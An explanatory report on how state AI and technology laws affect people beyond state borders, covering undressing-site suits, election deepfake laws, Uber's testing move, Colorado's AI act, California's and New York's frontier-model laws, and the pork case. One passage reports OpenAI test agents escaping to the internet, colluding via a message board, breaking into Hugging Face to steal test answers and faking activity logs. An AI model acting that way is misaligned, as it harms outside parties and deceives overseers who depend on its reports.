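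In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, some of whom were abroad. The sites had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He relied on existing state and federal laws, including those against unfair business practices. His office reported that by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

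Closing a site protects possible victims everywhere, but if the site only blocks users in California, a man in Nevada can still use it to make an image of a woman in Sacramento. The city's count combines closed and blocked sites, so it gives little evidence of how much of the benefit reached other states. It also doesn't show how many users moved to a new site. Operators can start another site cheaply because they don't need to train their own model.

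### Election deepfakes

By the end of 2025, 26 states had enacted laws on deceptive or harmful AI content in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibit such content, and the other 24 require a label. Most of the laws apply only for a set period before a vote, ranging from 30 to 120 days. Mississippi's law has a maximum penalty of five years in prison, while the laws in Nevada and the Dakotas set no penalty.

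Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, tested whether candidates in these states used less AI. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and city office from 2023 to 2025 and collected the candidates' websites, emails and X posts where they could find them. They used commercial software to estimate how much of the text came from AI, and an OpenAI model was used to check the images for AI content. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples, and the model flagged 6.1% of the images. They then scored each candidate from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (all AI content).

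They used difference-in-differences, as the studies of stay-at-home orders did. Negative numbers mean less AI content under a law.

| Office | Candidates | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| City | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero, so Gueorguieva and colleagues report a modest association in federal races and none overall. They warn that neither result shows what the laws caused.

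The numbers are less precise than this summary suggests. The average House candidate scored about 0.06 on a similar scale in 2024, so a difference of 0.035 would be more than half of that. A law about deceptive images is unlikely to have such a large effect on the text of campaign websites. The interval for all candidates ranges from a near-total disappearance of AI content to an increase of about a third. The study found no clear overall effect, but it could have missed a large one.

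The federal estimate also relies on few states. The method uses only states whose legal status changed between elections, and the whole dataset has 14 of them. Nearly all the federal candidates ran in November 2024. Only 18 House candidates ran in 2023 or 2025, all in special elections, so few states can have had federal races both before and after their law.

In a separate analysis in the same study, by contrast, candidates under a disclosure law had about 6% more AI content than candidates under no law, and those under a prohibition had about 15% more, after adjusting for party, funding and other differences. Legislators may have acted first in states where campaigns were already using AI heavily. The federal result depends so much on the choice of comparison that it deserves little weight.

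The overall null result does not show leakage, because the study measured all detectable AI content and most of the laws cover only the deceptive kind. Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 items, of which 65 are made with AI and one of those is deceptive. A perfectly effective ban on deceptive AI content would cut the AI items from 65 to 64, a change no study of this kind could detect. A disclosure law might not change the total, because a campaign can comply by adding a label.

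Gueorguieva and colleagues found an AI disclosure on only one website and on none of the 505 AI-flagged images posted on X. The missing labels don't prove lawbreaking, since most states don't require one on, for example, an AI-written paragraph about road repairs. The data also exclude video, where the most damaging deepfakes are likely to be, and the comparison omits about 45% of the candidates because they had no content to score.

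Even a perfect study of candidates would miss much of what could cross a border, because outside groups, consultants and anonymous accounts in other states can also make deepfakes about a local race. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had commissioned the calls. New Hampshire did not yet have an election deepfake law, so it charged him under older laws. Once the state had identified Kramer, it could bring him to trial even though he was from another state, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls nationwide, fined him $6 million.

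Courts have further limited what states can do. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued California in 2024 over two new laws, one of which let candidates and others sue people who distributed deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of that law a month before the November election and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. Gueorguieva and colleagues still count California as a regulated state, which would tend to hide any effect the laws had elsewhere.

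The other law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The judge struck it down too, because federal law protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. This may be the more serious loss for a state worried about deepfakes from outside, because a platform can act on a post about a California election wherever its author is, while the state would have to find the author first.

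## Uber's move to Arizona and Colorado's rewritten AI law

A self-driving car endangers only the people on the roads it uses, while chatbots and deepfakes can reach a state's residents from anywhere. A state can end the danger within its borders by ordering the car off its roads, but the company can then take the car to another state. Uber did this in December 2016 when it moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a woman fifteen months later.

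Companies could not escape Colorado's 2024 AI law by moving, as Uber did, because the law covered decisions about jobs, loans and homes in Colorado. The legislature backed down and replaced the law before it took effect.

### Sixteen cars leave San Francisco

In mid-December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, Uber argued that the permit was only for cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them, which its prototypes could not yet do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. On December 22, the fleet left for Arizona.

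Galvan (2016) reported in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative to California. He promised Uber "open arms and wide open roads". Under an order he had signed in 2015, a company could test self-driving cars without applying to the state, as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary.

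The California permit cost only $150, and about 20 companies already held one. In 2016, Uber probably objected less to the price than to the public reports on crashes and system failures that the permit required, or to the state's authority over its cars. It obtained a permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in California on a small scale, while continuing in Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

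The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to take over. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

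The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the video that showed whether they were watching the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016, most of them minor. Arizona's agencies told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

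### Whether the move caused the death

How much danger California's decision moved to Arizona depends on what Uber would have done otherwise. If Uber had stayed in San Francisco without a permit, it would have run the same software in the same way on busier streets. Compared with that, the leakage rate was close to 1, or somewhat lower if Tempe's wide roads were easier to drive on.

If Uber had applied for the permit instead, California would have required trained operators, earlier testing under controlled conditions, and reports of every crash. But it did not require a second operator or oblige companies to let their cars brake in an emergency. California granted Uber a permit a year before the crash, so the company's practices did not stop it from qualifying. The permit process might have reduced the risk a little, but it probably would not have saved a pedestrian in Herzberg's position.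 The NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has examined whether state rules make self-driving tests safer.

Sixteen cars left San Francisco, and Uber had about 40 in Tempe by the time of the crash. If each car was equally likely to hit someone, the cars from California accounted for about 40% of the risk in Tempe. Uber might have gone to Arizona anyway, since its rival Waymo was already testing there (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). But the governor's welcome may have led Uber to put more cars there, which would raise that share.

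So the move probably changed the location of the risk more than its size. It also put the tests under a state government that had chosen not to ask how Uber managed them, and the NTSB faulted Arizona for this. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Self-driving rules after the crash

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The company resumed public testing that December in Pennsylvania, with two people in each car and speeds of up to 25 miles per hour. Under guidance Pennsylvania had published in July 2018, a company testing at higher speeds needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash in Tempe had significantly influenced this guidance. Arizona, however, had not changed its own rules by November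 2019, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

State rules have not generally loosened since then. In June 2019, 29 states had some policy on self-driving cars and 21 had none on testing. Arizona's legislature wrote much of the governor's approach into law in 2021, but Pennsylvania made state approval mandatory in 2022, and Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles.

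California's rules did not drive the industry away either. By January 2019, 62 companies held permits to test there with an operator in the car. By November 2019, only 16 companies had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report.

A later case in California ended differently from Uber's. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and within days the company stopped its driverless cars in every state. Moving the cars would have solved little, because San Francisco was Cruise's most important market and the crash had damaged public trust everywhere. Still, when Cruise resumed driving in 2024, it started in Phoenix.

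### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced decisions about people's work, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care, or legal and government services. A landlord who used software to screen tenants for a Denver apartment could not avoid the law by moving the apartment to Wyoming.

Developers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in treatment or results. They also had to explain the system's limits to the businesses that bought it and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Businesses that used the systems, such as banks and employers, had the same duty of care. They needed a risk management program and a yearly assessment of the system's effects. They also had to tell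 people that they were using AI, explain a refusal, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Many small businesses were exempt from some of these duties.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but published his reservations and asked legislators to change it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026.

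### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's AI act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company alleged that the act restricted free speech, was too vague, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and improperly regulated businesses outside Colorado.

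The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would cause discrimination, because a company that fears liability for unequal results may adjust its system by race or sex until the results are equal. The department also objected that the act exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity.

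The first objection has some merit, because adjusting results by group is a simple way to reduce legal risk. But the act required reasonable care, not equal results. A lender could, for example, remove a variable that predicted an applicant's race better than it predicted repayment, without setting a different standard for any group. The court has not ruled on these questions.

Weiser agreed to pause enforcement while the case was on hold. The court's April 27 order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Weiser may not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI can make the request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The replacement act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but companies probably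 won't face penalties under it until some time later.

### What the replacement dropped and kept

The Colorado House approved the replacement 57 to 6 on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removed the requirements for risk management programs and yearly assessments.

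The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* kept much of the disclosure required by the earlier law. It covers technology that plays more than a trivial role in a major decision and affects its outcome. A business must tell people when it uses such technology. After refusing someone a job, loan or home, or offering much worse terms, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for details, correct wrong data, and get a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must still document their systems' uses and limits.

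Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act makes liability under it harder to avoid. Courts must divide responsibility between an AI system's developer and its user according to fault, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

The loss of the yearly assessment was probably the most serious, because individual explanations cannot reveal a pattern. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 600 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 equally qualified men. Under the new act, each of the 600 women can learn which kinds of data the tool used and have a person reconsider her application, but none of their letters would show that the tool rejected 200 more women than men. Under the old act, the employer had to look for such a gap but could keep the result from the public.

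Enforcement will be modest. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the 2026–27 budget year, though the act will be in force for only half of that year.

Both sides were still contesting the details at a hearing in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least another 12 months to comply. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this offer would not bind the department later. EPIC, a privacy group based in Washington, D.C., and two other national organizations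 asked for stronger rules.

### Where the pressure came from

The act's opponents in court, xAI and the federal Justice Department, came from outside Colorado. xAI is a Nevada company with its headquarters in California. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that an administration proposal in July still singled out the act, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

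But the law also had opponents in Colorado. Polis had wanted changes from the start, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the product of several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and those worried about its cost to companies with customers or employees in the state. The suit came only five weeks before Polis signed the replacement, so it cannot explain why legislators had already delayed the act, though it may have forced them to decide.

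A duty on developers would also have affected people outside Colorado, and about 56 Americans live outside the state for every one inside it. If a yearly assessment in Denver had exposed a fault in a hiring tool, the developer would probably have fixed it for all its customers, because developers usually sell one model everywhere. The repeal may therefore have deprived people in other states of a protection that their own legislators had never considered. It also spared developers everywhere the cost of providing it.

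xAI itself may now have little to fear from the law. The new act excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for major decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A version of Grok that xAI sold to banks for judging loan applicants would still count.

### Illinois and Texas

Two other states had rules on AI discrimination in force by the time Colorado replaced its law. Illinois amended its civil rights law in 2024, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Employers there may not use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if this has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a substitute for race. They must also tell workers and applicants that they are using AI.

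Texas legislators began with a bill similar to Colorado's. The version that became law in June 2025 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A hiring tool that accidentally excluded women would break the Illinois rule but probably not the Texas one.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
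| Who must comply | Developers and users | Developers and users | Employers | Developers and users |
| Unintended discrimination | Duty to take reasonable care | No new duty | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Notice to people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly from government agencies and health providers |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | State agency, and injured people can sue | Attorney general |

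Of the four, Illinois has the strictest ban on discriminatory results, and it also lets individuals sue. But its rule attracted much less opposition than Colorado's, probably because it added only a few sentences to a familiar law and placed no duties on out-of-state developers. Employers with workers in Illinois were already used to complying with its civil rights law, whereas Colorado's original act created new paperwork for software companies, including those that had never dealt with the state.

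### Testing the race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each state loosens its rules to attract businesses from the others, until all of them have weaker rules than they wanted. For example, suppose two states split an industry worth 10 evenly if their rules match, and a strict rule is worth 2 to each state's residents. If both have strict rules, each gets 5 + 2 = 7.

Suppose a state that loosens its rule alone attracts 8 of the 10. It then gets 8, and the strict state gets 2 + 2 = 4. Each state does better by loosening whatever the other does, so both loosen and end up with 5. But if the looser state attracts only 6 of the 10, it gets 6, which is less than the 7 it had before, so neither state has a reason to loosen. Whether the states race to loosen their rules therefore depends on how many businesses would move, or on how many moves legislators expect.

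Businesses do respond to some local rules. Factories can escape them by leaving, as Uber's test cars did. The economist Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under strict air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with other counties. Some of those jobs had moved to the other counties, so the comparison counts them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

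A company cannot escape a law like Colorado's by moving its office. The act applies to anyone who does business in Colorado and makes covered decisions about Colorado residents, wherever they are based. It also protects nonresidents seeking an opportunity in the state, such as a Nebraskan who applies for a job in Denver. A company could avoid the law only by giving up its Colorado customers and employees.

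Nobody seems to have documented a company relocating because of a state AI law. Taft reports that many people in the technology industry feared companies would avoid Colorado, but that doesn't show that any did, and the 2024 act never took effect. Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, but its announcement gave no reason. A company could also have decided not to open an office in Colorado, but such decisions rarely leave a public record.

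Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, argue that a company can choose a place with favorable rules and then press other governments to follow. They base this on research on regulation in general and offer no data on relocation. They also note that legislators often justify a policy by pointing to competing states, especially their neighbors. Such arguments can weaken a law even if no company would have moved. In March 2025, for example, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, warning that it would discourage investment and new jobs.

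The better-documented risk is that companies will respond to a state's regulation by excluding people who live there. In 2021, Colorado began requiring employers to state pay in job advertisements. Several large companies responded by advertising remote jobs open to people anywhere in the United States except Colorado. This became less practical after California, Washington and New York adopted similar rules, because companies would have had to turn away far more applicants.

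An employer could treat Colorado's AI act in the same way, but it would gain less. California's own rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*), and a large employer that must build a notice and appeal process for Californians can extend it to Colorado at little extra cost. The two sets of rules apply to different businesses, though, and some companies will have to follow only Colorado's.

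## California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models

Colorado's act applies to decisions about people in Colorado, so a lender can follow it there without changing what it does in Ohio. California and New York have passed laws on how companies develop and test the most capable general models, known as frontier models. A company usually develops such a model once for all its customers, so what it does to comply with one state's law also affects people in other states.

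### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

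SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Developers that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have more duties.

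A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it takes the results into account before releasing a model, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

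All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law sets no safety standard. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow that framework. A company whose framework promises little therefore has few commitments it can be fined for breaking. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and smaller frontier developers do not face them.

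Legislators had narrowed the bill in response to opposition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and left out models below the computing threshold.

### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had passed its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

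Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the amendments brought the act into line with SB 53. It now has the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it still differs in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must disclose who owns them and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

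Illinois came next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, WGLT, 2026) reports the signing and describes the act as part of a push for a national framework built by the states. Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts in June, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

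| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can meet all the requirements in this table by reporting within 72 hours (24 in an emergency), hiring an auditor and protecting whistleblowers. The states arrived at a common threshold without a federal law, and that threshold resembles the common trigger for closing that Ontario's counties needed in the pandemic simulation. CSIS attributes much of the laws' similarity to a small group of companies, researchers and advocacy groups that advised legislators in several states and in Europe.

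California's SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which keeps local rules from adding to the patchwork of state laws.

### One model for everyone

SB 53 has no clause limiting it to conduct in California. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use online would almost certainly meet that condition.

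Frazier (2025) explains in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that if one state changes how a company trains its AI model, people in the other 49 get the changed model too. A training run costs millions or even billions of dollars and uses data and computers from around the country, and companies do not train their leading models separately for each state.

Because a model is trained once for all users, companies face a much simpler choice than they did under California's privacy law. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, earns $10 billion a year, and has 12% of its users in California. If a California rule on training adds $20 million to the cost, the company can apply it to everyone for $20 million. A separate model for California would cost more than $1 billion, and leaving the state would cost $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. The extra cost would have to rise more than fiftyfold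 before either alternative became cheaper than applying the rule nationwide.

This reasoning applies to training and to tests of the finished model. It is weaker for the filters and instructions that companies add afterwards, because companies can change these without retraining and could vary them by location. The reasoning also does not show that SB 53 changes any model, because the act does not set rules for how companies train. A company could comply by publishing a description of what it already does.

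If the laws make a catastrophe less likely, most of the benefit will go to people in other states and countries. The leakage rate would be about −7 if all Americans shared the reduction in risk equally, and about −200 if everyone in the world did. A legislature that considers only its own residents has little reason to pass such a law, but California may have acted because several leading developers are based there and their products worry its voters.

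Like Colorado's act, SB 53 applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters, so a developer that still served Californians could not easily escape it by moving.

### What outsiders learn

Anyone with an internet connection can read the frameworks and release reports. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that describes how it handles the risks the act covers. But California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its promises or misleading the public about them.

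Outsiders can also use the documents to look for violations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. People outside California could have made the same accusation, but only California's attorney general could have taken it to court.

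Compliance is hard to judge even in California. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

Incident reports are much less useful to outsiders than the frameworks, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they do not have to tell officials elsewhere. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. The summary may not contain much, because the law covers only a handful of developers and their identities must be hidden.

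The laws faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when AI agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack.

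The attack caused harm across a state line, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and Mission Local reports none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to produce it does not count.

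OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test, so the state could arguably have treated the attack as the fourth kind of incident. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its reporting criteria are the same as California's.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, and the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

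On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The subjects include mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On November 18, Newsom's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

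Such rules would affect outsiders far more than SB 53 does. If a developer spends $10 million a year on frameworks and reports and passes the cost on to 100 million customers, each pays ten cents a year. A mandatory test could delay a model for everyone. A shutdown order from California could cut off users in Ohio, who had no vote on the rule, though it might also protect them from a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments decide whether to adopt such rules. It argues that other governments will also want to know that companies have tested their models properly and to hear when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

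### Models the laws do not reach

California would have trouble enforcing SB 53 against a developer abroad. The act covers any "person" who trains a frontier model, and a foreign company that belongs to a large group could meet the revenue threshold because its affiliates' revenue counts. But the attorney general would have to sue the company and collect the fine, which could be impossible if the company had no assets in the United States. A Chinese developer that gives its model away and has no office or paying customers in California would risk little by ignoring the act.

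Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to contain. Releasing the weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, so a covered developer would have to publish a report first. Afterwards, anyone can remove the model's safeguards on their own computers. That person is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power they used or intend to use. SB 1047 would have covered some modified models if the modification cost at least $10 million. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since many open models, including many from overseas, are already available.

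The computing threshold leaves out models trained with less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with a reported training cost of about $6 million, though the full development cost was probably much higher. New York's original bill would have covered cheaper models that learn from larger ones, as R1 did, but the legislature removed that provision. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, but he later signed a law with the same computing threshold.

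CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, the range where the EU's strictest duties begin. The list of three must be incomplete, because companies often keep their training figures secret. It includes no Anthropic model, yet Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the act. People outside a company may therefore be unable to tell whether the law covers it.

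The EU can also apply its strictest duties to a model below its threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### The pork case

The U.S. Constitution may also limit how far a state's rules can affect people elsewhere. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

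Its main target is protectionism, such as a law that favors local farmers over farmers in other states. Courts may also strike down a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on trade between states is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there.

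The Supreme Court's most relevant recent case concerned California's rules for pork. Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so firms elsewhere would bear most of the cost of compliance. Two farming organizations sued but conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as farmers elsewhere.

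The challengers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) asked the Supreme Court for an "almost per se" ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling trade outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the precedents they relied on all involved protectionism, and that nearly all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders. According to National Review (2023), none of the nine justices accepted the proposed ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that the ruling generally narrowed the doctrine.

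The farmers also argued that the burden on them outweighed the benefits to Californians. The justices split on two questions.

| Justices | Could a court weigh this burden against these benefits? | Did the complaint show a substantial burden? | Would they dismiss the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Yes |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | No |

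Six justices thought a court could do the weighing, and five thought the farmers had described a substantial burden. Only four agreed with the farmers on both points, so the farmers lost 5–4. A challenger with stronger evidence of a burden might persuade Sotomayor and Kagan and win.

The complaint had estimated that the rule would raise farms' costs by about 9.2%, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture later compared store sales data from California and the rest of the country. They found that the affected cuts became about 20% more expensive in California after the state began enforcing the rule in 2023, with increases ranging from 16% for bacon to 41% for loin.

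So Californians paid a good part of the cost of their own rule, although farmers had argued that outsiders would bear it. The estimate assumes that the rule did not change prices elsewhere. The true effect is larger than 20% if the rule also raised those prices, and smaller if the pork that California no longer bought lowered them. The data also cover only the first months, when farmers were still converting their barns.

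### Whether one state may govern a national market

Frazier argues that the pork ruling does not fit AI. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California and raise the rest as before, but a developer cannot set aside part of a training run for one state. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he adds that such laws govern people who had no say in choosing the legislators. He reads the RAISE Act sponsor's promise to keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world" safer as a tacit admission that New York was regulating beyond its borders. He would let states regulate local uses of AI, such as those in schools and hospitals.

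Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, also argue that one state should not govern the others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, extends Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories, complaining that fumes from some state experiments are escaping the hood, the ventilated cabinet where chemists handle dangerous substances. This comparison fits SB 53 less well than it fits a rule that harms outsiders, because the act's main effect outside California so far has been to give people information.

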